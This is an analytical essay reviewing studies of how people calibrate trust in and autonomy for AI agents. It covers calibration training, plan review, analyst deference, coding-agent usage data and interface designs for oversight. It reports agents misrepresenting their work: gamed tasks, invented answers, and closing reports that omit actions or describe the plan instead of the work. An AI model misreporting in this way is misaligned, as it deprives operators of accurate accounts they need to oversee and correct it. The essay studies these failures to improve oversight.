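*why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misrepresent their work without any sign in their reasoning that they planned to. Before a misleading report, a model typically reasons, "Let me summarize what I've done." Models that cheated more as agents also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that does not exist. This might reflect a general habit of bluffing, although developers' priorities could explain both behaviors.

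Reasoning that mentions a shortcut is a good reason to reject an agent's work, but the absence of such a mention is much weaker evidence that the work is sound. An operator who wants to know whether the agent opened a file or ran a test is better off checking the record of its actions.

### Training agents to know when they will fail

The strongest reply to the second premise is that agents' confidence is uninformative because of how developers train them, and that developers could train them differently. As discussed earlier, tests that give no credit for admitting doubt encourage confident guesses. A scoring rule can instead reward agents for stating confidence that matches how often they are right.

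Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used the Brier reward, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. At every step, the agent stated a probability c that it would eventually complete the task. Its reward for that statement was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the agent succeeded in the end and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

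1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The agent can influence only the last term, which is zero when c equals p, so overstating or understating its chance of success lowers its average reward. If an agent with a 20% chance of success states 90%, it earns 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, for an average of 0.35. If it states 20%, it earns 0.36 when it succeeds and 0.96 when it fails, for an average of 0.84.

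Hathidara mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based game. He tried four versions of the reward, each with an extra term to keep the agent's stated probabilities from bunching together or at the extremes. Calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Much of that improvement was easy to achieve, as Hathidara points out. The agent succeeded at only about 20% of the chores, and failed attempts took more steps, so only 6% of all its steps belonged to successful attempts. Its average confidence had been 48%. An agent that stated 6% at every step would have had almost no calibration error.

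Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control version, which Hathidara rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format, reached 0.71. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

He then separated two skills that these figures combine. One is knowing that some tasks are harder for the agent than others, and the other is knowing that one attempt at a task is going worse than another attempt at the same task. In ALFWorld, the gains came from the first skill, and he found no significant improvement in the second. In TextWorld, a collection of text adventures, the agent became better at telling good attempts from bad ones over the first three steps, but this advantage faded over the whole game.

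An engineer would benefit from an agent that can tell which kinds of task it is more likely to fail and whether it has failed a particular task, but needs the second skill more. An agent with only the first could report that changes to refunds are riskier than changes to the checkout page, which a record of past jobs would also show, but not whether today's refund fix had gone wrong.

Hathidara's models were small by current standards, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones might learn more from the same training. He trained each version for ALFWorld only once. The results in a third environment, an online shop, were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded there. He also trained a separate agent for each environment, so it is unclear whether calibrated confidence would carry over to unfamiliar work.

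Another advantage of games over most jobs is that it is always clear whether the player has won. If the shop trained its agent on test results, the refund fix would count as a success because it passed every test. With the Brier reward, the agent would then learn to be more confident about similar fixes.

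## Does trust turn into more autonomy?

An engineer who believes a false report has misjudged one job. The agent gains autonomy only if the engineer also decides to watch the next job less closely. The third premise, that people grant more autonomy to agents that seem more competent, is about that second decision. Most experiments on tone and explanations measure only whether people accept an answer they can already see, but someone who lets an agent act unwatched is accepting work the agent hasn't done yet. The students who used OpenClaw, for instance, were mostly satisfied with its email to a professor but still objected that it had sent it without confirmation.

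### Agents that answer for the team

The quiz matches in *AI, Take the Wheel* separated the decision to take an agent's advice from the decision to let it act. On some questions, teams of experienced players saw suggestions from two AI agents and chose whether to use them. On others, an agent could buzz in and answer for the whole team before anyone had seen its answer. If it was wrong, the team lost its chance at the question, and if the wrong answer came early, the team also lost five points. Teams could mute an agent to stop it from buzzing in for the rest of the game, but it still offered suggestions on the questions where people had the final say.

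One agent buzzed in on a question that began by describing a large-headed man in a colourful top hat. It answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted an agent. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active. They captured 79% of the gain available to a team that knew in advance how its agents would do. By the same standard, 73% of muting decisions came too late, 18% came too early, and only 9% came at the best moment. The early ones were about ten questions early in a twenty-question game. This standard is harsh, because a team has little reason to mute an agent before seeing it make mistakes.

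In these matches, teams gave agents more autonomy when they thought them more competent, and they judged competence largely by results. That supports the third premise but counts against the fourth, that review and experience do not correct the error. But the players soon learned whether an agent's answer was right, and they lost points for every mistake. Few operators have these advantages. The shop, for example, might not hear about its yen refunds for weeks.

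### Taking part in the plan

Many agents write a plan and ask for approval before they start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether helping with the plan makes people better judges of it. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. Some participants could edit the agent's plans, and others could not. Within each group, some could approve or change each action, while the rest left the actions to the agent. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

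The table covers the 63 people who had no control over either stage. The trust figures are derived from the scores He and colleagues published.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
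| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

He et al. counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups averaged 50% or 51% on this measure. Half of the agent's plans were sound, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

This measure is a little unfair to the participants. The credit card plan counted as flawed even though it usually gave the right result. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Judging participants by results doesn't make them look much better, though, because their trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

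The researchers had expected editing to work like debugging and make people more critical. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their trust was not significantly better calibrated on any task, and on the alarm task it was worse. On average, their edits made the three sound plans worse. The edits improved the currency plan, but only 10% to 13% of these participants ended up with a correct exchange.

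He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people. In the currency plan, for example, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. A person could follow that instruction, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left out a transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, but someone checking only whether the plan made sense would see nothing wrong with it.

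Another reason may be that seeing the agent carry out a plan gives evidence of whether it works, while editing the plan does not. Trust among the people in the table fell sharply, from 89% for the plan to 52% after the currency exchange, but about half of them still trusted a result that was wrong every time.

These results are more relevant to the fourth premise than the third, because the researchers decided how much control each group had and participants' trust could not change it. They also did not compare plausible plans with clumsy ones, so it is only a guess that plausibility was the cause. Newer models plan much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so trusting every plan does less harm with them.

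### Analysts and a coin flip

An agent can also take over decisions that formally belong to the person. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. The practitioners worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. They had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory programme for farms.

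*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four judgement calls that the analysis required, each with two defensible options. For instance, analysts had to choose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or in proportion to its production. For each call, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

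Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched it 50% of the time if it had no influence, so 86% is consistent with the agent settling 72% of the decisions and the analysts settling the rest independently. KIberblick reports that when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. More often, the agent spoke before the analyst had taken a side. It spoke first on 77% of the decisions, and on 39% of all decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

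The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the recommendation depended on the earlier calls. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four calls were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who read these justifications would rarely learn that an agent had shaped the analysis. The analysts who didn't mention the agent may have known it influenced them, since people justifying a method normally explain why they chose it, not who suggested it. Slightly more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as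 more their own than the agent's.

The analysts also had good reason to work with the agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the agent prevented about nine in ten serious flaws. Both options were defensible on every judgement call, so following the agent can't be counted as an error, and we can't describe the 86% as overreliance.

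凤凰网 also reports that trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent. Under a simple version of the third premise, more trusting analysts should have deferred more. But a sample of 50 people is too small to rule out a moderate link, and when nearly everyone follows the agent, deference varies too little to show much effect of trust.

The trial varied what the agent argued for, but every analyst's agent was fluent. No group had an agent that stated the same preference in a few blunt words. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal in a discussion pulls later judgements towards it, and even a bare number can have this effect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an agent's preferences can decide an expert's analysis, but it leaves open whether the agent's fluency contributed.

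### Finishing work without understanding it

Most delegated work can have wrong answers, unlike judgement calls. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, from designers to data scientists, spend 30 minutes on a task the company had used in hiring. Working with a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

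The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute label. Without guidance, the agent did this in a circular way. For example, it might label everyone who works late and attends few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict those labels from working hours and meetings. The model would match the labels nearly every time without learning anything about who leaves. In Ma and colleagues' own trials, the agent's first attempt reported accuracy of around 90% or more for this reason. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

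Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid analysis. This may be partly because participants who never trained a model could not train a circular one. The loss of understanding is clearer. Ma and colleagues afterwards asked participants how their models worked and grouped them by their answers. Those who understood their work well had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but could not explain how their models worked and had not realised that the data did not record who had left.

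Expertise helped only when people used it. One expert passed the work to three subagents, did not look at their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

Before the session, Ma and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those with higher scores were more confident in their output afterward (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid. This is some evidence for the fourth premise, because confidence tracked prior trust rather than the quality of the work.

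The results give less support to the third premise. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. The designer with the lowest trust score still relied on the agent because they lacked the skills to do the work alone: "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." An operator in that position may give a lot of autonomy to an agent that does not seem competent.

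Ma and colleagues had 20 participants, so they present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Experts in the sample tended to be more trusting, and only one participant combined high expertise with low trust, so the effects of expertise and trust are hard to separate. The time limit probably also encouraged delegation, because the original applicants had several days.

### What users of coding agents do

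Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, and people may behave differently after months with the same agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records from Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to have all actions approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

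Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people still oversee the agent as they gain experience, but they let it work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action in advance. Consistent with this, people most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information.

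But more interruptions don't necessarily mean that people pay as much attention as before. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Once approvals are automatic, interrupting is one of the few controls left, so people would use it more even if they were watching less. They can also interrupt only for problems they notice, and nothing in the refund agent's work would have prompted the engineer to stop it.

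The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect who keeps using the product. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users approve everything automatically from the start and the other 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second stay for 750 sessions, the share of automatic approvers rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Following the same people over time would separate this effect from a real change in behaviour.

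Users appear to guard some decisions more closely than others. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. The pattern was similar in an earlier Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, where people made most of the decisions about what to do and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it.

The rejected plans contrast with the near-universal trust that He and colleagues found. Users of a coding agent often know their own project and are affected by the result, whereas He's participants were judging an unfamiliar agent in a simulation. But people may also reject a plan without finding a fault in it, because they prefer another approach.

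A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that an engineer is rubber-stamping an agent's requests, and it could even be too low. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day and one is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. An engineer who approves 97% rejects six, and the rate alone doesn't show whether the harmful one is among them. Anthropic's August research also found that human reviewers miss dangerous commands.

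### Other reasons to let go

Some of the extra autonomy given to agents may be justified, since it is sensible to supervise a better agent less closely. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the February research relied on Claude to classify sessions, and an agent that overclaims in the record could lead Claude to judge a session more successful than it was.

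The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that they grew steadily, without a jump when a new model came out, which suggests that better models aren't the only cause. Other causes may include more ambitious projects, improvements to the product and growing trust among heavy users. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

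Convenience probably affects autonomy too. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If people set autonomy by an agent's chance of success, we would expect them to watch complex work more closely. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. An engineer who expects an agent to fail often may still approve everything automatically in a test copy of the shop, where mistakes do no harm, so that setting would be weak evidence of trust.

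Fatigue could produce the same records as trust. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands may stop reading them, a complacency that researchers also observe with other reliable machines, and may eventually turn the requests off. Fewer and better-chosen requests would help a tired user, but an overtrusting one needs better evidence about the agent.

Anthropic thinks people grant models less autonomy than they can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Claude Code's longest turns, by comparison, lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need, not the time the agent works.

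The success rate is a bigger problem for the overhang argument. With the review and repair times assumed earlier, skipping review of an agent that fails half the time would lose ten hours on average. An agent that can sometimes finish a long task may still need someone to check its work every time. Anthropic also sells the agent, which gives it a commercial interest in wider use.

Still, people can grant too little autonomy. The one quiz team that lost points by muting its agents muted them too readily, and analysts who refused to work with Claude Code would probably have made more serious errors. The usage records don't show whether most users grant too little, because they measure how much autonomy people grant but not how often the agent deserved it.

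Fluent prose could play a part in any of these explanations, but none requires it. A user whose trust grows over 750 sessions has seen hundreds of results and read hundreds of reports, and Anthropic's data can't separate the effect of the results from the effect of the reports.

### Separating fluency from reliability

None of the studies above tests whether fluent language leads people to give an agent more autonomy. An experiment would need to vary the language, hold reliability fixed and let people decide what the agent may do. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and confidence of answers, Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive explanations were, and Yazan and colleagues varied warmth, but all of them measured how people judged individual answers. People could delegate in the study by Biswas and colleagues and in the quiz tournament, but the agents in those studies differed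 in accuracy.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) measures autonomy better than most studies. Participants saw three AI advisers respond to eight everyday dilemmas, then chose which, if any, they would consult on new tasks, allow to draft a message for review, or allow to act on their behalf. These options closely match steps on the ladder of autonomy. But the advisers differed in whether their decisions and reasons matched the participant's own values, not in how well they wrote.

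*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) presented 73 experienced users with scenarios in which agents fail and asked how each failure would affect their willingness to keep delegating. Their answers are useful for comparing failures but may not match how they would behave, since Ma and colleagues found only a weak link between stated and actual delegation.

*AI, Take the Wheel* calls for experiments that randomly vary an agent's confidence or the quality of its explanations. Its own matches could not isolate these effects, because an agent that sounds confident may also be answering easier questions.

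A direct test could use the refund agent's work. Researchers would prepare a fixed set of code changes, some of them faulty, and write two reports on each, one polished and the other plain and awkward, with the same facts and stated doubts. After several jobs, each engineer would decide whether the agent must ask before every action, ask only before changes go live, or work without approval. Researchers would penalize engineers for missed faults and for time spent on reviews, to discourage both too much trust and too much caution.

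If 40% of engineers let the agent with plain reports work without approval and 50% let the one with polished reports do so, reliably detecting the difference would take about 390 engineers per group. Each group would be larger than the combined samples of He and colleagues, Herdagdelen and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues. A company that runs a coding agent could reach that number quickly by varying the style of the agent's reports and recording which permissions users change. It would also need to check the finished work, since users might grant the agent more autonomy because clearer reports had helped them catch its mistakes.

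## Interfaces that show performance apart from confidence

Operators can depend less on an agent's prose without waiting for that experiment. The engineer read the refund agent's summaries because they were the quickest thing to read. Designers have tried several ways to give people better information or to make them think before they read the agent's account.

| Design | What the engineer would see | Mistake it targets |
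|---|---|---|
| Track record | "Refund changes: 4 of 6 worked" | Trusting the agent with refunds because it did well on the checkout page |
| Numerical confidence | "70% likely to work", shown apart from the report | Treating every job as equally safe |
| Evidence for each claim | A link from "all tests pass" to the tests and the currencies they use | Accepting claims without looking behind them |
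| Independent check | A warning from a separate program or model | Relying on the agent's account of its own work |
| Judging first | A request to list risky cases before the report opens | Adopting the agent's view before forming one |

### Track records

People respond to a model's stated accuracy even when its advice is the same. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, while others had no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but people who had read 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often.

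Halfway through the first experiment, a screen showed people their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before this screen, and just over 1% afterwards. In a second experiment, the model scored only 55% in the first half, and people who had been told it was 90% accurate then followed it no more than people who had been told 60%. A third experiment compared stated accuracies of 90% and 50%, and this wider gap still had an effect after people had seen the model's score. Seeing how a model performs on the task at hand can therefore largely override the accuracy its developer advertises, though some of the first impression may remain.

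An operator's memory of how well an AI has performed is less reliable than a count of its right and wrong answers. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review an AI that drew boxes around objects in photographs. People who corrected the boxes rated the AI as less accurate than did those who only marked its answers right or wrong, and both groups thought it was getting worse. In similar experiments with an AI that sorted texts by topic, people thought it was getting better. The AI's accuracy stayed constant in both cases.

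A single accuracy figure for a whole system doesn't help people choose which answers to doubt, and it may not even persuade them to rely enough on a good system. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the revised version of Cohen and colleagues' paper on puzzles and arguments, reports that students in the first puzzle experiment knew the AI had been about 76% accurate, but still reached only 50% accuracy themselves after seeing its answers.

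A record of the AI's accuracy by task type is more useful, at least in principle. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had 225 people identify birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. Participants who had help from an AI were told that it was 90% accurate overall. Some were also warned about the kinds of cases it handled badly, for instance that it was right only 20% of the time on reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

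People with these warnings did better than people with no AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, which people already classified well on their own. Their overall scores were not significantly better than those of people who had the AI without warnings, so it is less certain that the warnings themselves helped. The clearest case was a pair of similar woodpeckers that the AI usually confused. People who saw its answers without a warning did worse than people working alone, but people who also saw the warning did not.

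The warnings did not improve accuracy on the reviews they marked. A review could only be real or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer on the reviews with many exclamation marks would have been right 80% of the time, but participants apparently did not work this out. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that a warning should help people decide what to do as well as whether to worry. "Refund changes: 4 of 6 worked" would be more useful with a second line, such as "both failures involved currencies without cents".

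### Numerical confidence

A confidence score is supposed to apply to the current job, unlike a track record, which covers past ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Half of the participants couldn't see the model's answer when deciding whether to let it make the prediction, which is closer to granting autonomy than accepting visible advice is.

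People who saw the model's confidence scores relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, even if they could not see its answer. Those who did not see the scores relied on it about equally whether or not it was likely to be right. This suggests that showing a number, without any prose, can affect when people delegate to a model. However, the experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions.

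Better-directed trust did not lead to better predictions. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. When they doubted the model, they had no better prediction to use instead. An engineer who sees a low score on a refund fix, by contrast, can run another test.

A bigger obstacle is that the confidence scores have to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence closely matched its success rate. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far from matching in this way. When people and an AI disagreed in the quiz matches of *AI, Take the Wheel*, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. Showing such an estimate as a prominent number beside the agent's report, instead of within it, would only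 make the overconfidence look more precise.

An operator could instead display how often the agent has succeeded at a given level of stated confidence. Suppose the agent has stated about 90% confidence on 40 past jobs and 22 of them succeeded. The display could read "When this agent states 90% confidence, about 55% of its jobs succeed", which corrects the overconfidence and uses arithmetic anyone can check. But if the agent states 90% on nearly every job, the display still can't show which ones are likely to fail. Training agents to state better probabilities may help, but the gains so far come mostly from recognising hard tasks.

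### Evidence attached to claims

An agent's report leaves out most of what the agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The closing report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report recovered about a fifth of the list of actions. Reports left out about as much in sessions that later needed correction as in those that did not. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

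An agent's summary rightly leaves out some of its actions, but the reader can't tell whether the missing ones matter. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about what they would want to check. Researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened, and they can't learn any of this from a confident account of the findings.

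The obvious remedy is to show the user everything the agent does. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that comes close to this. The agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user can edit its plan, take over its browser, approve risky actions, and trace the final answer back through a list of steps and screenshots.

On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user. The simulated user was a language model that had a human-written plan for each task, and it supplied the final answer when the agent gave none. The result shows how much a knowledgeable partner can add, but not that real people notice an agent's mistakes.

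*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, with 12 people each, in which users often missed the agent's errors. In the first study, people used the agent for tasks such as working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. Six times the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. On another task, the user read the log and believed its list of three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

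The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished job. A flowchart showed the steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed which of the task's requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. People recognised 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures are only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process especially prominent.

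The last study combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and screenshots, and compared this with a version of the ordinary display.

| | Ordinary display | Checklist with linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Time taken when people recognised a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

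The counts in the second row can be calculated from the published averages. People caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary one. The new display's four-point advantage came entirely from two cases in which users of the ordinary display rejected a correct result. People found errors somewhat faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they missed one. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

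The green ticks in the checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The checklist was tidier than the agent's report, but the researchers prepared it by hand from that report, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. For the refund agent, a tick beside "all currencies tested" should come from the test program's output, with the currencies listed, and a missing currency should be as visible as a failed test.

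Pointing people to specific evidence has worked better in at least one setting. In the quiz matches, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited particular clues in the question. Teams had just heard the question, so they could check those clues against it in seconds.

### Checks by something other than the agent

The most convincing check on a refund fix is a test refund in yen, because the amount that arrives doesn't depend on how anyone describes the fix. Many jobs have no such test, or only an incomplete one, so operators turn to a second model to check the work. The results vary a good deal, as with the bug-hunting reviewers described earlier.

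Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small Claude model to judge whether session logs supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The logs did not support 63 of the claims, but the model had judged 37 of those supported. Simple matching rules could not settle these claims, so they were harder than average, and the researchers rightly drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues' detector, which used a much stronger model and a list of common errors, caught most unfaithful claims. The label "checked by a second AI" could therefore cover very different levels of reliability, so a checker needs a track record too. An operator can build one by planting known faults in old jobs and counting how many the checker finds.

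A checker that only compares the report with the log would also have missed the refund bug, because the tests did pass. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test for this kind of fault. They took software projects with detailed written requirements and changed five behaviours in each, so that the code violated the requirements but still passed every existing test. For example, they made a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning when it should accept only exact matches. Language models then had to find the changes and point to the evidence.

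Sun and colleagues also gave the models a version of the material organised by a conventional program with no language model. The program grouped related pieces of code, linked them, and set them beside the matching requirements. With this help, none of the eight models did worse on any of the three measures for the altered projects, and nearly all did better. But the highest score on any measure was 0.73 out of 1, so even the best models missed a lot.

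In another part of the test, the models read 100 real sessions up to the point where a user objected to something the agent had decided, and had to identify the decision. An operator needs something similar, a short list of choices to confirm, such as "I assumed that every currency has cents". The organised material helped most models here too. But Sun and colleagues mainly measured models and describe only five cases of people using the system, so it is unclear how many of the flagged decisions an operator would read.

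### Judging first

The designs so far add information. Cognitive forcing instead makes people think before they take in the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

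| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the harm that wrong suggestions caused. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. For an operator, that trade is worthwhile if accepting a bad change does much more harm than delaying a good one. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment is not evidence that judging first is the best of them.

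When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better with the designs they liked less and trusted less. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy thinking hard, who followed 77% of the wrong suggestions without forcing and 57% with it. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant, although the two drops may not really differ in size. An engineer who finds a forcing step tiresome will look for a way to turn it off, so it makes sense to save it for changes that could do serious damage.

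Committing to an answer can also make people defend it. The quiz teams always gave their own answer before seeing those of two AI agents. When a team's answer was wrong and one of the agents agreed with it, the team failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time, which shows that a second opinion can reinforce a mistake. No teams saw the agents' answers first, so the matches cannot show whether committing to an answer made teams more stubborn.

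An engineer who delegates a refund fix usually has no answer of their own to commit to first. But they could take a minute to write down a test before opening the report, for example "refund 1,000 yen and check that 1,000 yen arrives". The result wouldn't depend on anyone's first guess. Two-sided explanations serve a similar purpose by listing reasons for doubt, but the agent or its developers still choose which reasons to list. I expect the written test to work better for jobs with a checkable outcome, though none of these studies tried it.

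### A rule for granting autonomy

A track record also allows an operator to calculate whether to keep reviewing an agent's work. Skipping review makes sense only if

failure rate × share of failures that review catches × loss per failure < cost of a review.

Suppose a shop's agent succeeded at 48 of 50 jobs, each failure costs the shop $200, and a $5 review catches 60% of failures. At the observed failure rate of 4%, a review prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 0.6 × $200 = $4.80, so skipping reviews appears to save 20 cents a job.

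Fifty jobs are too few to support such a fine judgement. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the true rates that fit a small sample, has an upper end of about 13.5%. An agent with that failure rate would still have about a 3% chance of failing two or fewer of 50 jobs. At 13.5%, a review prevents about $16 of losses, more than three times its cost, so the engineer should keep reviewing.

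Using the upper end is cautious, but a less cautious method gives the same answer. If the engineer adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, a common correction for small samples, the estimated failure rate is 3 in 52, or 5.8%, and a review prevents $6.92 of losses. The record may also understate the failure rate. If the two failures were found only by reviews that catch 60% of failures, the true number was probably about 3.3, and a review prevents $8 of losses.

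With these costs, a review costs more than it saves when the failure rate is below about 4.2%. The agent would have to complete another 121 jobs without a failure to bring the upper end of the interval below that rate. An agent with no failures would need 89 jobs in total, but the engineer in the refund case stopped reviewing after twelve.

An agent's record may not predict how well it will do on new kinds of work. Suppose an agent completed 48 of 50 jobs successfully. If 44 of the jobs were changes to the checkout page, six were changes to refunds, and both failures were among those six, the agent succeeded on only four of the six refund jobs.

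| Record | Observed failure rate | Loss a review prevents at that rate | Upper end of the interval | Loss a review prevents at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs (2 failures in 50) | 4% | $4.80 | 13.5% | $16 |
| Checkout (0 in 44) | 0% | $0 | 8% | $10 |
| Refunds (2 in 6) | 33% | $40 | 70% | $84 |

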